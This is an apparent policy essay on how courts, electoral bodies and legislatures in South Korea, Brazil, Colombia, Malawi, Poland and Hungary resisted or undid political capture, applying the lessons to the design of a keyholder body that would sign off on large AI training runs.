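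### The rule for a keyholder charter

An outside guarantor of a keyholder body should be able to suspend any disputed change, not only a removal, within days and without a vote of governments. The offender should lose more from the penalty than it gains from capture, and the guarantor should be able to take the penalty from money or benefits that the guarantor already controls. Neither the accused nor any single ally should be able to block a penalty, and a state facing a similar accusation should have no vote. The penalty should continue until the repair is in force and working, and the guarantor should publish its reasons for lifting it. A party that leaves should give long notice, lose the benefits of membership and remain answerable for anything it did before it left.

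## Where courts, electoral bodies and legislatures held out

Outside bodies usually act too late to stop a takeover, so much depends on what people inside the country do in the first hours or weeks. Polish Supreme Court judges who refused to leave got their posts back, and Israel's Supreme Court struck down a limit on its own powers. Institutions in South Korea, Brazil, Colombia and Malawi also stopped presidents from seizing or keeping power. The outcome in each country depended on who had chosen the institution's members, whether enough of them could meet, and who carried out their decisions.

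### South Korea's parliament votes during the night

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. His party held 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. He said the opposition had paralysed the state by repeatedly impeaching his officials and cutting his budget. His decree banned all activity by parliament and political parties.

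Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament, at least 151, demand it, so Yoon had to keep them from meeting. He told commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Police closed the gates, and some members climbed over the fence. Parliamentary staff and ordinary citizens barricaded the entrances against the soldiers (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*).

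About two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law, the members inside the National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end it. Eighteen of them belonged to his own party. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

The Constitutional Court later said that parliament was able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The constitution gave parliament the power to stop Yoon, but parliament could not have used it if the troops had cleared the building.

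Impeaching the president takes 200 votes. A first attempt on 7 December failed because nearly all of Yoon's party stayed away. A week later 204 members, at least 12 of them from his party, voted to impeach him. The vote suspended him from office.

### A constitutional court with three empty seats

The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove Yoon for good. The president formally appoints all nine justices, but parliament selects three and the chief justice of the Supreme Court nominates another three. As Won (2025) explains in *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*, removing a president takes six votes, and the law requires seven justices to hear a case. In December 2024 the court had only six, because parliament's three seats had been empty since October.

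The opposition Democratic Party was partly to blame. By custom, each of the two largest parties picks one justice and they agree on the third, but the Democratic Party refused to follow that custom, according to The Korea Times' *3 Constitutional Court justices to retire, sparking fears of operational paralysis* (2024).

The court could open Yoon's case only because it had already suspended its requirement for a seven-member quorum at the request of one of his own officials. Parliament had impeached Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, and without a quorum she might have stayed suspended from office indefinitely. The court granted her request on 14 October, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Grants Injunction in Favor of Broadcasting Commissioner Lee Jin-sook*. Yoon's office welcomed the decision.

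Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had also set aside a quorum rule it could not meet, and the Polish government refused to publish the judgment. The South Korean order caused no such conflict, probably because it came before anyone knew it would help remove a president.

The Korea Times (2024) reported that the justices still disagreed about whether six of them should decide a case. With six, a single dissent would have saved Yoon from removal, and he had appointed one of the six. The parties now swapped positions on filling the vacancies. The opposition quickly selected three justices, and the acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint them until both parties agreed. Parliament impeached him too. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three, one from each side.

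| Justices in office | Dissents that would have saved Yoon |
|---|---|
| Six, in December 2024 | One |
| Eight, from the end of December | Three |
| Nine, if Choi had appointed the third | Four |
| Six, after two terms ended on 18 April 2025, if the third seat had stayed empty | One |

In February the court ruled unanimously that Choi had violated parliament's rights by not appointing the third justice. He ignored the ruling, so the court had good reason to finish before 18 April. On 4 April all eight justices voted to remove Yoon. The case took 111 days, compared with 91 for the president removed in 2017 (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

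The justices agreed that the opposition should have been more willing to compromise, but held that Yoon had to respond by political and legal means, not with troops. The Standard's *Profiles of South Korea* lists only one of the eight as Yoon's appointee. His liberal predecessor chose two, a former chief justice chose at least two, and each main party chose one. The eight did not always agree. Eleven days earlier they had split over whether to remove Han from office, and only one voted to do so.

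South Korea's presidential office took down its flag 20 minutes after the Constitutional Court upheld President Yoon's impeachment (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Earlier, in January, Yoon's security service had used barricades to stop investigators from arresting him, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. Police returned twelve days later in much larger numbers, and most of the guards let them through.

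### The South Korean verdicts

In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He maintains that he used his lawful powers, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). Another sentence, of seven years, mainly for obstructing his arrest, became final in July. He received a third sentence over drones sent into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. In December an appeal court reduced it from 30 years to 23 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*).

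A court also sentenced Han to three years in prison in November 2026 for withholding the appointments of the three justices. It found that he had wanted to stall the trials over martial law, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s ex-PM Han Duck-soo gets 3 years’ jail*. The judges acknowledged that no law explicitly required an acting president to make the appointments. A clearer law might have prevented or shortened the dispute.

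By December 2026 prosecutors had charged 56 people with insurrection offences, and trial courts had acquitted 15 of them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. On 19 November the Supreme Court called martial law unconstitutional but overturned part of Han's conviction for assisting it, because prosecutors had not proved what he intended.

The Democratic Party, which now governs, accused the chief justice of "judicial insurrection", and some of its leaders threatened to impeach him, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. The party that led the resistance to Yoon in parliament may therefore become a threat to the courts.

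### Brazil's courts and Jair Bolsonaro

Brazil's electoral court runs elections and judges disputes about them. Three of its seven members come from the Supreme Court and two from the next-highest court. The president appoints the other two from lists that the Supreme Court draws up. President Jair Bolsonaro therefore had little influence over the body that ran the October 2022 election. He had claimed for years, without evidence, that its voting machines were open to fraud.

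On the day of the runoff, highway police stopped buses carrying voters, many of them in regions that favoured Bolsonaro's opponent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The electoral court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered the police to end the operation. The court announced Lula's victory, by 50.9 percent to 49.1, about three hours after polls closed. The speaker of the lower house, an ally of Bolsonaro, accepted the result that night, which made it harder for others to reject it later.

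Bolsonaro's party asked the court in November to discard the runoff votes from more than half of the machines. Moraes told the party to include the first round, in which the same machines had elected its own members of Congress. When it did not, he rejected the request within a day and fined the party's coalition 22.9 million reais.

On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. That night Moraes, who also sat on the Supreme Court, suspended the governor responsible for the capital's police and ordered the authorities to clear the protesters' camps. Soldiers initially kept the police out of the camp at army headquarters, but the police cleared it the next morning. The full Supreme Court upheld the suspension by nine votes to two. The dissenters were the only two judges Bolsonaro had appointed.

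In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of plotting a coup, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. He began serving the sentence that November. The former heads of the army and air force had testified that he discussed with them plans to overturn the election and that they refused to take part. The court could try him partly because the commanders had not obeyed him in 2022.

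### Did Brazil's Supreme Court gather too much power?

Critics have good grounds for saying that Brazil's Supreme Court overstepped its powers. In March 2019 the court's president opened an inquiry into threats and false news about the judges, although no prosecutor had asked for one. He chose Justice Alexandre de Moraes to lead it instead of drawing a judge by lot, as is usual. Moraes could then order searches, arrests and the removal of online posts in cases where the court was also the victim. Early on, he ordered a magazine to take down an article about the court's president, but he withdrew the order within days.

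The court's defenders say it acted because nobody else would. Bolsonaro's prosecutor general, Augusto Aras, rarely moved against the president who had chosen him. This fairly explains much of what the court did from late 2019 onwards, but not how the inquiry began. Aras's predecessor was still in office then, and she tried to close it. The full court upheld the inquiry in 2020 by ten votes to one.

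The trial raised similar objections. Moraes took part in the verdict although prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill him. Lula had appointed three of the four judges who voted to convict, including his former personal lawyer and his former justice minister. Luiz Fux, the dissenter, thought the case belonged in another court and the evidence was too weak. The court had moved criminal trials from the full bench to panels in 2023, and Bolsonaro's two appointees had no vote because they sat on the other panel.

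The evidence against Bolsonaro remains serious, and a court cannot let defendants disqualify judges by threatening them. But a verdict by all 11 judges would have been harder to dismiss as partisan. Concentrating power in Moraes let him act within hours on 8 January, but it also left few people able to correct him when he went too far. An institution can give one member emergency powers but require the others to confirm each order within days, and it can choose that member by lot.

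### Colombia's ruling against a third term

On 26 February 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court voted seven to two to strike down a law calling a referendum on whether President Álvaro Uribe could run for a third term that May. The plan was popular, and Congress had approved it. Uribe's supporters had collected millions of signatures for the referendum and argued that the people should decide.

The Senate elects the court's nine judges for single eight-year terms. It chooses each judge from a list of three names. The president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State (the highest administrative court) each supply the lists for three seats. Three of the judges who ruled in 2010 came from Uribe's lists, and one of them voted against him.

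The majority found that the signature campaign had spent far more than the law allowed and that Congress had changed the question voters had signed. It also held that a third term would change the constitution too deeply to be introduced by amendment. One reason was that the constitution had set the terms of judges and other officials on the assumption that presidents would leave sooner. The court had accepted some change to the rules in 2005, when it allowed Uribe a second term.

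Uribe accepted the decision the same day. It was also easy to carry out, because officials only had to refrain from holding a referendum. A court that orders an arrest needs police to obey it, but to defy this decision Uribe would have had to find people willing to organise an illegal vote. Keyholders would have a similar advantage when they refuse a request, provided the chips cannot run without their approval.

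### Malawi's annulled election

On 3 February 2020 five High Court judges in Malawi, sitting as a constitutional court, gave an order that was much harder to carry out. They unanimously annulled the May 2019 presidential election and required a new one within 150 days. The electoral commission had declared President Peter Mutharika re-elected with 38.6 percent of the vote, about three points ahead of Lazarus Chakwera, but many of the official result sheets bore correction fluid. The judges also ruled that a winner needed more than half of the votes.

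The president appoints Malawi's judges on the recommendation of a judicial service commission, and parliament must confirm the chief justice. Mutharika therefore had some influence over the courts, but no simple way to replace a panel during a case. The five judges reported an attempt to bribe them, and soldiers escorted them to court for the verdict. In 2021 a court convicted a prominent banker of the attempted bribery.

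Mutharika called the ruling a miscarriage of justice and appealed, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it in May. In June, eleven days before the new vote, the government told the chief justice to go on leave until he retired. It said he had more days of leave than working days left. Judges and lawyers protested, and the High Court suspended the order.

A new electoral commission took over about two weeks before the vote, which was held on 23 June, 141 days after the judgment. Chakwera won with about 59 percent. Five years later, he lost an election to Mutharika and handed over power. This is good evidence that the judges had protected the elections and not just one candidate.

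### What cross-country studies find

A few successes cannot show which protections matter in general, so political scientists compare many countries. For a long time their results conflicted, as some studies found a close link between formal and actual independence and others found none. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), Melton and Ginsburg suggest that researchers had studied protections one at a time, when they work only in combination.

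One study compared six constitutional protections with estimates of how independent courts were in practice. The protections were an explicit statement that judges are independent, appointment for life, selection by more than one body or a judicial council, a demanding removal procedure, narrow grounds for removal, and protected salaries. Only the rules on selection and removal made a difference, and they did so in combination.

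The cases of capture show why it matters both who picks judges and whether the government can dismiss them. Judges picked by the governing party may not want to oppose it, even if their posts are secure. If several parties pick them, they may want to oppose the government but not dare to if it can dismiss them. Colombia's court had both protections in 2010, since three institutions had drawn up the lists of candidates and the judges served fixed terms without re-election.

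Melton and Ginsburg also found that the effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions checked the executive. The second finding fits South Korea, whose court depended on parliament to fill its seats. The first is more surprising. It may be because governments in established democracies often leave judges alone by custom, so written rules make less difference there.

In *Judicial Independence in the EU* (2020), however, the economists Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found that EU countries with stronger formal protections for their courts did not have more independent courts in practice, and sometimes had less independent ones. Denmark and Finland have trusted courts and relatively few formal safeguards, while several post-communist members adopted elaborate judicial councils because people did not trust their courts. Countries with weaker courts may therefore add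 more safeguards, so the finding does not mean that safeguards reduce independence. It does show that copying a respected country's rules, or adding more of them, may not make courts as independent as that country's.

Douglas Gibler and Kirk Randazzo (2011) examined whether courts that are independent in practice help democracies survive. Across 163 countries from 1960 to 2000, they found that well-established independent courts made a slide towards authoritarian rule less likely. New courts did not offer the same protection. This is discouraging for a keyholder body, which would be new when governments first tested it.

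*Can Courts Be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (2022), by Jeffrey Staton, Christopher Reenock and Jordan Holsinger, draws on about a century of data from around the world. They accept that judges cannot physically stop a determined government, but they argue that courts still help by making leaders more careful about acts that look unlawful and by giving the opposition a reason to wait for a ruling instead of turning to force. If they are right, courts have much of their effect before a crisis, and dramatic judgments are a poor measure of their value.

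Countries fairly often recover from periods of democratic decline. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues counted every such period since 1900 and found that about half later turned into renewed democratisation. The share rose to almost three quarters over the last 30 years. These figures include countries where voters, parties or the army were mainly responsible for the recovery, so they do not measure the effect of courts. They also provide little evidence about whether written rules made the difference.

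### Why these successes can mislead

Acting quickly helped institutions only where officials obeyed them. This is easy to miss because people study cases that worked, such as Yoon's removal. El Salvador's constitutional judges also acted within hours in 2021, when they declared their dismissal unlawful, but the police sided with the government and the judges lost their posts.

Kenya had a mixed result. In September 2017, its Supreme Court voted four to two to annul a presidential election, a decision as bold as the later one in Malawi. The opposition leader withdrew from the new election because he did not trust the electoral commission. The day before the vote, the court was due to hear a request to postpone it, but only two of its seven judges appeared, short of the quorum of five. Gunmen had shot the deputy chief justice's driver the previous evening. The election went ahead, and the sitting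 president won with 98 percent of the vote.

Even a list that included every failure might be too short to show which protections work. Suppose a protection raises an institution's chance of surviving an attack from 30 to 40 percent. A researcher would need about 350 attacked institutions with the protection and 350 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The EU, by comparison, has 27 member states. A protection may therefore be useful even if a study finds that it had no effect.

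Actual independence is also difficult to measure. Many datasets rely on experts who score how often a government obeys its courts. If the experts raise Brazil's score because its Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro, any link the data show between independent courts and resistance to coups will be partly a result of the scoring. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that expert scores may also reflect the mood of the time. Using measures such as how often governments lose elections, they found much less evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy. But these measures can miss the capture of a court, which can happen years before the government next wins or loses a vote.

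The hardest problem is that political competition may produce both independent institutions and resistance to attacks on them. Rivalry makes parties want fair courts, and it can also give a president's opponents the votes to stop him. South Korea's rival parties negotiated its 1987 constitution, which included a constitutional court with members chosen by all three branches of government. In 2024 the opposition held 192 of the 300 seats in parliament, enough to end martial law without votes from President Yoon's party. Yoon's plan might have failed even if the court's appointment rules had been somewhat different. If his party had held those 192 seats, the existing rules might not have stopped him.

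Researchers can adjust only roughly for how competitive a country's politics is, because they have to estimate competitiveness too. The studies therefore support dividing appointments and protecting members from dismissal, but they don't show how well these safeguards would work if one party controlled most of the appointing bodies. A keyholder charter can give those bodies separate votes but can't ensure that their interests differ.

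## Restoring a captured institution in Poland and Hungary

When a party that has captured an institution loses an election, its appointees stay in office, protected by the rules that should have protected the people they replaced. If the new government follows those rules, the losing party can keep blocking its laws through them. If the new government breaks the rules, it repeats the original abuse and sets a precedent for the next majority.

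The governments trying to restore captured institutions in Poland and Hungary have very different powers. In Poland, Donald Tusk's coalition, in office since December 2023, can pass statutes, but a hostile president can veto them. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won enough seats in April 2026 to change the constitution on its own.

### How Poland replaced its judicial council

Tusk's coalition wanted judges to elect the 15 judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary, as they had before 2017. President Andrzej Duda blocked its first bill in 2024, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the second in February 2026. The coalition lacks the 60 percent of the vote needed to override a veto, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence* (2026).

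Nawrocki's office objected that parliament, which represents all Poles, would lose its role in choosing the council. It also said the bill would exclude many candidates by requiring ten years' experience as a judge and five in the current post. Nawrocki himself warned that the bill would cast doubt on around 3,000 judges whom the captured council had nominated, and on all their rulings, as Notes from Poland (2026) reported. The government replied that Law and Justice's own reforms had already put those appointments in doubt.

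The coalition then used the 2017 law itself. Judges' assemblies across the country voted on candidates, and on 15 May 2026 the Sejm elected 13 whom the assemblies had backed and the governing parties had proposed, plus one nominee each from Law and Justice and the far-right Confederation. The old members' terms had ended three days before, so nobody lost a seat early, but the coalition had to wait almost two and a half years.

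The new council first met on 11 June and elected Dariusz Zawistowski as chair. He had led the council until Law and Justice ended its members' terms in 2018, according to OKO.press's *Ofensywa praworządnościowa. Sędzia SN Zawistowski nowym szefem KRS* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026) reports that the new council had passed 143 resolutions on individual judges by 18 September. Of these, 81 let judges work past 65. In all of 2025, the old council approved 37 requests to do so and refused 66.

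Filling vacancies has been slower. Nearly a thousand posts were empty in June because the justice minister had not advertised them while the old council could still choose the nominees. The new council made its first nomination on 23 September, for a court in Szczecin (OKO.press' *Odnowiona KRS zaczyna nominować sędziów. Jest pierwsza nominacja* (2026)). Its nominees can take up their posts only if President Nawrocki appoints them, and he has refused some judicial appointments.

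Control of the council also mattered in a dispute over who could discipline judges. In 2025 the minister dismissed the chief disciplinary officer and his two deputies, but they rejected this and kept bringing charges against judges. The council provides their offices and staff, and its former members had protected them. The new council declared the dismissals valid at its first meeting.

Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, who chaired the old council, accuses the coalition of inconsistency in Rzeczpospolita's *Była szefowa KRS o Ziobrze*. She points out that parliament chose the new council's members by the same procedure the coalition had condemned for years, and despite an interim order from the Constitutional Tribunal. Her objection about the order is weak, because the EU court had found in December 2025 that the tribunal was not independent. Her objection to the procedure is stronger. The judges'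 vote made the new council more independent of politicians, but no law required the coalition to respect the result, so another majority could ignore the judges when the members' four-year terms end in 2030.

### Judges of disputed status

Replacing the council did nothing about the judges it had already nominated. On 22 October 2026 the Sejm passed a bill on them by 231 votes to 200, according to TVN24's *Ustawa praworządnościowa przyjęta. Ma uporządkować status sędziów*. It would have cancelled the old council's nominations from March 2018 to May 2026 and repeated the competitions for the posts. What happened to each judge depended on his or her earlier career:

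| Position before the disputed appointment | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| Trainee judge or court assistant | The judge stays |
| Judge in another post | The judge returns to that post |
| Another legal profession | The judge loses the office |

Judges in the middle group could have kept working in their current court until the new competition ended. People who had lost cases before disputed judges could have reopened those cases only in limited circumstances.

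Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 30 November. TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek* quotes him as rejecting a division of judges into "better and worse". He argued that the constitution protects judges from removal and that an ordinary statute could not undo their appointments collectively. On the same day he gave more disputed judges senior positions in the Supreme Court, according to OKO.press' *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026).

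Judges disagree about the veto too. In Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta*, Marek Antas, who heads an association of judicial school graduates, says the bill would have paralysed some courts, because up to 90 percent of their judges took office after 2017. But the bill exempted judges at the start of their careers and let promoted ones keep working, which means far fewer would have left at once than his figure suggests. Jacek Tylewicz, of the judges' association Themis, replies that because of the veto, litigants will keep challenging judgments over who issued them.

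Delay makes the problem harder to solve because disputed judges decide more cases every month, and undoing those decisions would hurt people who relied on them in good faith. Leaving everything in place also causes problems. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said in Interia's *Prezydent zawetował ustawę praworządnościową, Żurek komentuje. "Pan Nawrocki śmieje się z Polaków"* that in November the European Court of Human Rights had resumed more than 1,600 Polish cases about the judicial changes. He says he has another plan but has not revealed it.

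### When removing a captured official is acceptable

International bodies spent years explaining why governments must not remove independent officials, so they have few precedents for removing captured ones. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights organisation in Budapest, collected the available standards before Tisza published its plans. Most come from the Venice Commission's opinions on Poland.

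The commission accepts that security of tenure is a means of protecting the rule of law and may give way when it prevents the repair of a captured institution. In 2024 it approved a plan to end the terms of the captured judicial council's members by statute. It did not regard this as equivalent to the 2017 law, because the purpose was to restore independence. But good intentions are easy to claim, so the commission also set conditions:

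- The government should explain in detail why the removal is necessary, and consult widely first.
- The measure should go no further than the problem requires.
- Disputed judges should get some individual assessment and a review by a court, although the review need not delay their removal.
- Council members should stay until their successors have been elected, so that the institution can keep working.
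- The new selection procedure should protect independence better than the one that failed.

In March 2026 the commission called the draft Polish bill on disputed judges essentially appropriate. It had been stricter about a proposal to replace the whole Constitutional Tribunal. It said that 12 of the 15 judges had been properly appointed, and that if one majority could replace them all, any later majority large enough to amend the constitution could do the same. The American legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele criticised the commission for giving too much weight to formal legality.

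The Helsinki Committee thinks Hungary's Constitutional Court is a different case from Poland's. Poland's 12 judges took office under rules that existed before the takeover, whereas Fidesz rewrote Hungary's nomination rules in 2010 so that it could choose judges alone. The distinction is useful because it depends on how judges got their seats rather than how they voted.

The European Court of Human Rights has made similar distinctions. It rejected a complaint by Armenian constitutional judges who had lost their posts in a constitutional reform, because the reform was meant to make their court more independent. But it ruled for two Ukrainian constitutional judges whom parliament had dismissed over a decision that widened the president's powers. It accepted that such a decision could justify dismissal if it flagrantly broke the law and was made in bad faith, but held that the judges were entitled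 to clear rules and an individual review.

### Hungary's 17th Amendment

On election night Magyar called on eight senior officials, including President Tamás Sulyok and the heads of the Constitutional Court and the Curia, to resign by 31 May. None had resigned by then. The government promised not to do anything like Fidesz's removal of András Baka.

Parliament adopted the 17th Amendment to the constitution on 13 July by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote, according to Adevărul's *Parlamentul ungar votează demiterea președintelui numit în timpul guvernării Viktor Orbán*. The amendment weakened Tisza's opponents but also limited the new majority:

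| Weakens officials or politicians from the Fidesz era | Limits Tisza's own power |
|---|---|
| Sulyok's term ends at once | The Constitutional Court can again review budget and tax laws |
| Constitutional judges must leave at 70 | Constitutional judges again elect their own president |
| The Budget Council loses its veto | The judiciary proposes up to three candidates for president of the Curia |
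| Nobody may serve more than 12 years in parliament | Fewer laws need a two-thirds majority, so later governments can undo more of Tisza's |

The age limit removed four of the 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, who had been Fidesz's prosecutor general. Fidesz counts five judges, in an analysis it gave to the Venice Commission (Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026)). Fazekas and colleagues, who work for the Helsinki Committee and wrote after the amendment was adopted, say the judges' terms ended as of 1 September 2026. Human Rights Watch had described the draft as ending them in the month after it took effect. That month was August, so the two accounts agree if the judges served until the end of it.

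Human Rights Watch compared the new limit with the one that forced out ordinary judges in 2012. The method was the same, and the constitutional judges had less notice, about seven weeks from the vote. But an age limit of 70 had applied to them until 2013, when Fidesz abolished it, which kept five of its preferred judges in office. The Hungarian legal scholar Pál Sonnevend argues that this earlier manipulation justifies applying the restored limit to sitting judges.

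The change also did not give Tisza control of the court. Fidesz had chosen seven of the 11 remaining judges alone and the other four with the support of part of the opposition. Even if Tisza fills all four vacancies with its own candidates, neither party alone will have chosen the eight judges needed for a majority.

Parliament chose Baka to succeed Sulyok, and he took office in August. His term lasts until a new constitution takes effect, or five years at most. He has more credibility than most as a defender of independent institutions because he lost his own post for criticising a government. But he too owes his office to one party's majority, and the post was open because a clause in the constitution ended Sulyok's term early.

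### No ruling before the removal

Sulyok tried to get an outside judgment first. At the end of May he asked the Venice Commission whether parliament could remove a president for political reasons. In June he asked Hungary's Constitutional Court whether constitutional amendments could end officials' terms. On 19 June seven of the court's 15 judges withdrew because they had a personal and direct interest in the case, and Polt took the case off the agenda.

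Their withdrawal was defensible, since an answer would have affected their own posts. It also meant that no Hungarian court ruled on the question. The petition was probably premature anyway, because the government had not yet published the amendment, and once parliament passed it, the court could review only the procedure.

The Venice Commission had planned an urgent opinion and sent a delegation to Budapest on 2 July. But on the day of parliament's vote, Sulyok's office announced that the commission would use its ordinary procedure and discuss the case in October (24.hu, *Üzent a Velencei Bizottság Sulyok Tamásnak*, 2026). The commission had still not issued an opinion by late November. Sereg (2026) expected it to adopt one at its meeting on 11 and 12 December, five months after the vote (*Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

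### The arguments over Sulyok's removal

Tisza had promised a change of president in its manifesto, and about 70 percent of Hungarians supported Sulyok's removal, according to Gizińska. The legal scholar Nóra Chronowski defends the removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Sulyok turned to the Constitutional Court only when his own term was in danger. In 2025 he had signed, without comment, an amendment that let a minister suspend dual citizens' Hungarian citizenship and prepared the way for banning Budapest's Pride march.

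Chronowski also argues that the clause was not a law aimed at one person, because such laws are disguised as general rules and this one was not. This argument is weak because the clause that ended Baka's term in 2012 identified its target just as openly, and the Strasbourg court still ruled against Hungary.

Another argument for removing Sulyok is that he might have vetoed the reforms, as Nawrocki did in Poland. Sulyok said he would sign whatever he was obliged to sign. The philosopher János Kis replied that this willingness was a reason to remove him, because he had been just as compliant under Orbán. Kis may be right about Sulyok's character, but if vetoing the reforms and signing them would both justify removal, Sulyok could not have avoided removal by anything he did in office.

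Human Rights Watch objected that the constitution already had an impeachment procedure. But the Constitutional Court, whose members Fidesz had chosen, would have made the decision, so the government had reason to distrust that procedure. The government could still have waited for the Venice Commission and, in the meantime, passed a narrower amendment limiting the president's power to delay urgent laws. Fidesz called the amendment "constitutional revenge". The constitutional lawyer Péter Hack, a former liberal politician, said that no European president had lost office in this way since 1950 (Magyar Nemzet's *Abszolút önkény* (2026)).

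Fazekas and colleagues think the amendment did too much and too little. They see no urgent need for the 12-year limit on members of parliament. The limit includes past service, so by Gizińska's count it bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again. An amendment in June had already used an eight-year limit to stop Orbán from returning as prime minister. These rules are the hardest to defend as repairs, because members of parliament aren't supposed to be independent of parties, and voters can remove them.

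On the courts, they wanted the government to go further. They argue that all judges whom Fidesz had chosen alone should have left, because that criterion, unlike age, addresses the defect in their appointment. They also wanted the opposition to have a real part in choosing the replacements. And they would have removed the Curia's president, András Zs. Varga, whom Fidesz had elected using a tailor-made law and against the judiciary's objections. The amendment instead lets judges start a removal. If this requires two thirds of the judges who vote, as politicians have suggested, he could stay in office even if a majority voted against him.

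Their proposal for the Constitutional Court is more consistent than the age limit, but riskier. It would have given Tisza 11 seats to fill at once. The Helsinki Committee had suggested requiring four fifths of parliament to elect new judges, and two thirds if two rounds failed. Tisza already holds two thirds, so it could have let the first two rounds fail and elected the judges alone in the third.

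Baka had proposed a different solution in April. All constitutional judges would lose their seats, but those who met new criteria could stand again. Half the new members, drawn by lot, would serve half a term, so that no later majority could replace the whole court at once.

### Towards a new constitution

The government calls the amendment temporary, but the officials it has removed will not return. It has promised a new constitution after at least a year of consultation, which was due to start in September 2026, followed by a referendum. It also asked the Venice Commission for advice on drafting the constitution, and the commission is considering that request together with Sulyok's case. Tisza could pass a constitution without any other party, so the consultation will limit it only if it chooses to listen.

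### The rule for a keyholder charter

A keyholder charter should say how to replace keyholders who gained their seats through capture. The grounds for removal should be a serious breach of the appointment rules or an appointment under rules that one party had changed alone. A keyholder's votes or party should never be grounds. The outside panel that hears dismissal cases should decide these cases too, and nobody who would help choose the replacement should have a say in who sits on the panel. A keyholder who loses should stay until a successor is ready, and may apply again. The successor should be chosen through the original appointment procedure. Earlier decisions should stand unless somebody they affected asks the panel, within a fixed period, to review them. If the panel has been captured, its work should pass to a second body in another country, which the charter should name from the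 start.

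## Testing a keyholder design against these methods

Suppose a government sets up a body of nine keyholders to approve every AI training run above a certain size. The chips start a run once any five have signed. The president appoints all nine to nine-year terms, with one ending each year, and parliament can amend the charter by a two-thirds vote. This design gives the keyholders more formal independence than many courts have, but a determined government could capture them within one or two elections.

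### Appointers and signatures

If a run needs approval from k of n keyholders, whoever controls k of them can approve it, and whoever controls n − k + 1 can block it, because too few are left to sign. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes for a veto, which is one too few. With a threshold of 5 of 9, it takes five keyholders to approve a run and five to block it. With 7 of 9, it takes seven to approve but only three to block.

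If each keyholder has a 30 percent chance of falling under the government's control, independently of the others, the chance that exactly i of the nine fall is C(9, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(9 − i), where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders from nine. Adding up these chances gives about a 9.9 percent chance that at least five fall, and about a 0.4 percent chance that at least seven do.

The draft charter lacks this independence because one president chooses all nine keyholders. If there is a 30 percent chance that the president picks only loyalists, there is a 30 percent chance that all nine seats are eventually captured, whatever the threshold. The first revision therefore lets three separate bodies fill three seats each. The table assumes a 30 percent chance of capture for each appointer.

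| Chance that captured keyholders can | Nine appointers | Three appointers | One appointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve a run, under 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 21.6% | 30% |
| block a run, under 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 21.6% | 30% |
| approve a run, under 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 30% |
| block a run, under 7 of 9 | 54% | 66% | 30% |

With several appointers, the higher threshold makes it unlikely that captured keyholders could approve a run, but more likely than not that they could block one. Wrongly approving a run is the worse mistake, because people may copy the resulting model and nobody could then recall it, whereas a wrongly refused run can usually go ahead a few months later. The second revision therefore requires seven signatures for a new run.

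Real appointers are not fully independent either, since one party may gain control of several. Suppose one event has a 5 percent chance of capturing all nine keyholders at once, and that otherwise each is captured independently, as before. The chance of a captured approval is then 14.4 percent under 5 of 9 and 5.4 percent under 7 of 9. Raising the threshold further cannot bring that chance below 5 percent, so after 7 of 9 it is better to make the appointers more different from each other.

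### Added seats, vacancies and other attacks

A government with two loyal keyholders could add seats and fill them with loyalists. Under the original draft, it would need three more loyalists if the charter still required five signatures, or six if the charter required a majority, by the same formula as for courts. Under 7 of 9, it would need five more if the charter still required seven signatures, or 23 if the charter required signatures from seven ninths of the keyholders.

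Under the proportional rule, however, this government could gain a veto by adding one seat and filling it with a loyalist, because the threshold would become 8 of 10 and three refusals would still block a run. If the threshold stayed fixed at seven signatures, adding seats could never give the government a veto. Since neither rule protects against both dangers, the charter should make the number of seats hard to change.

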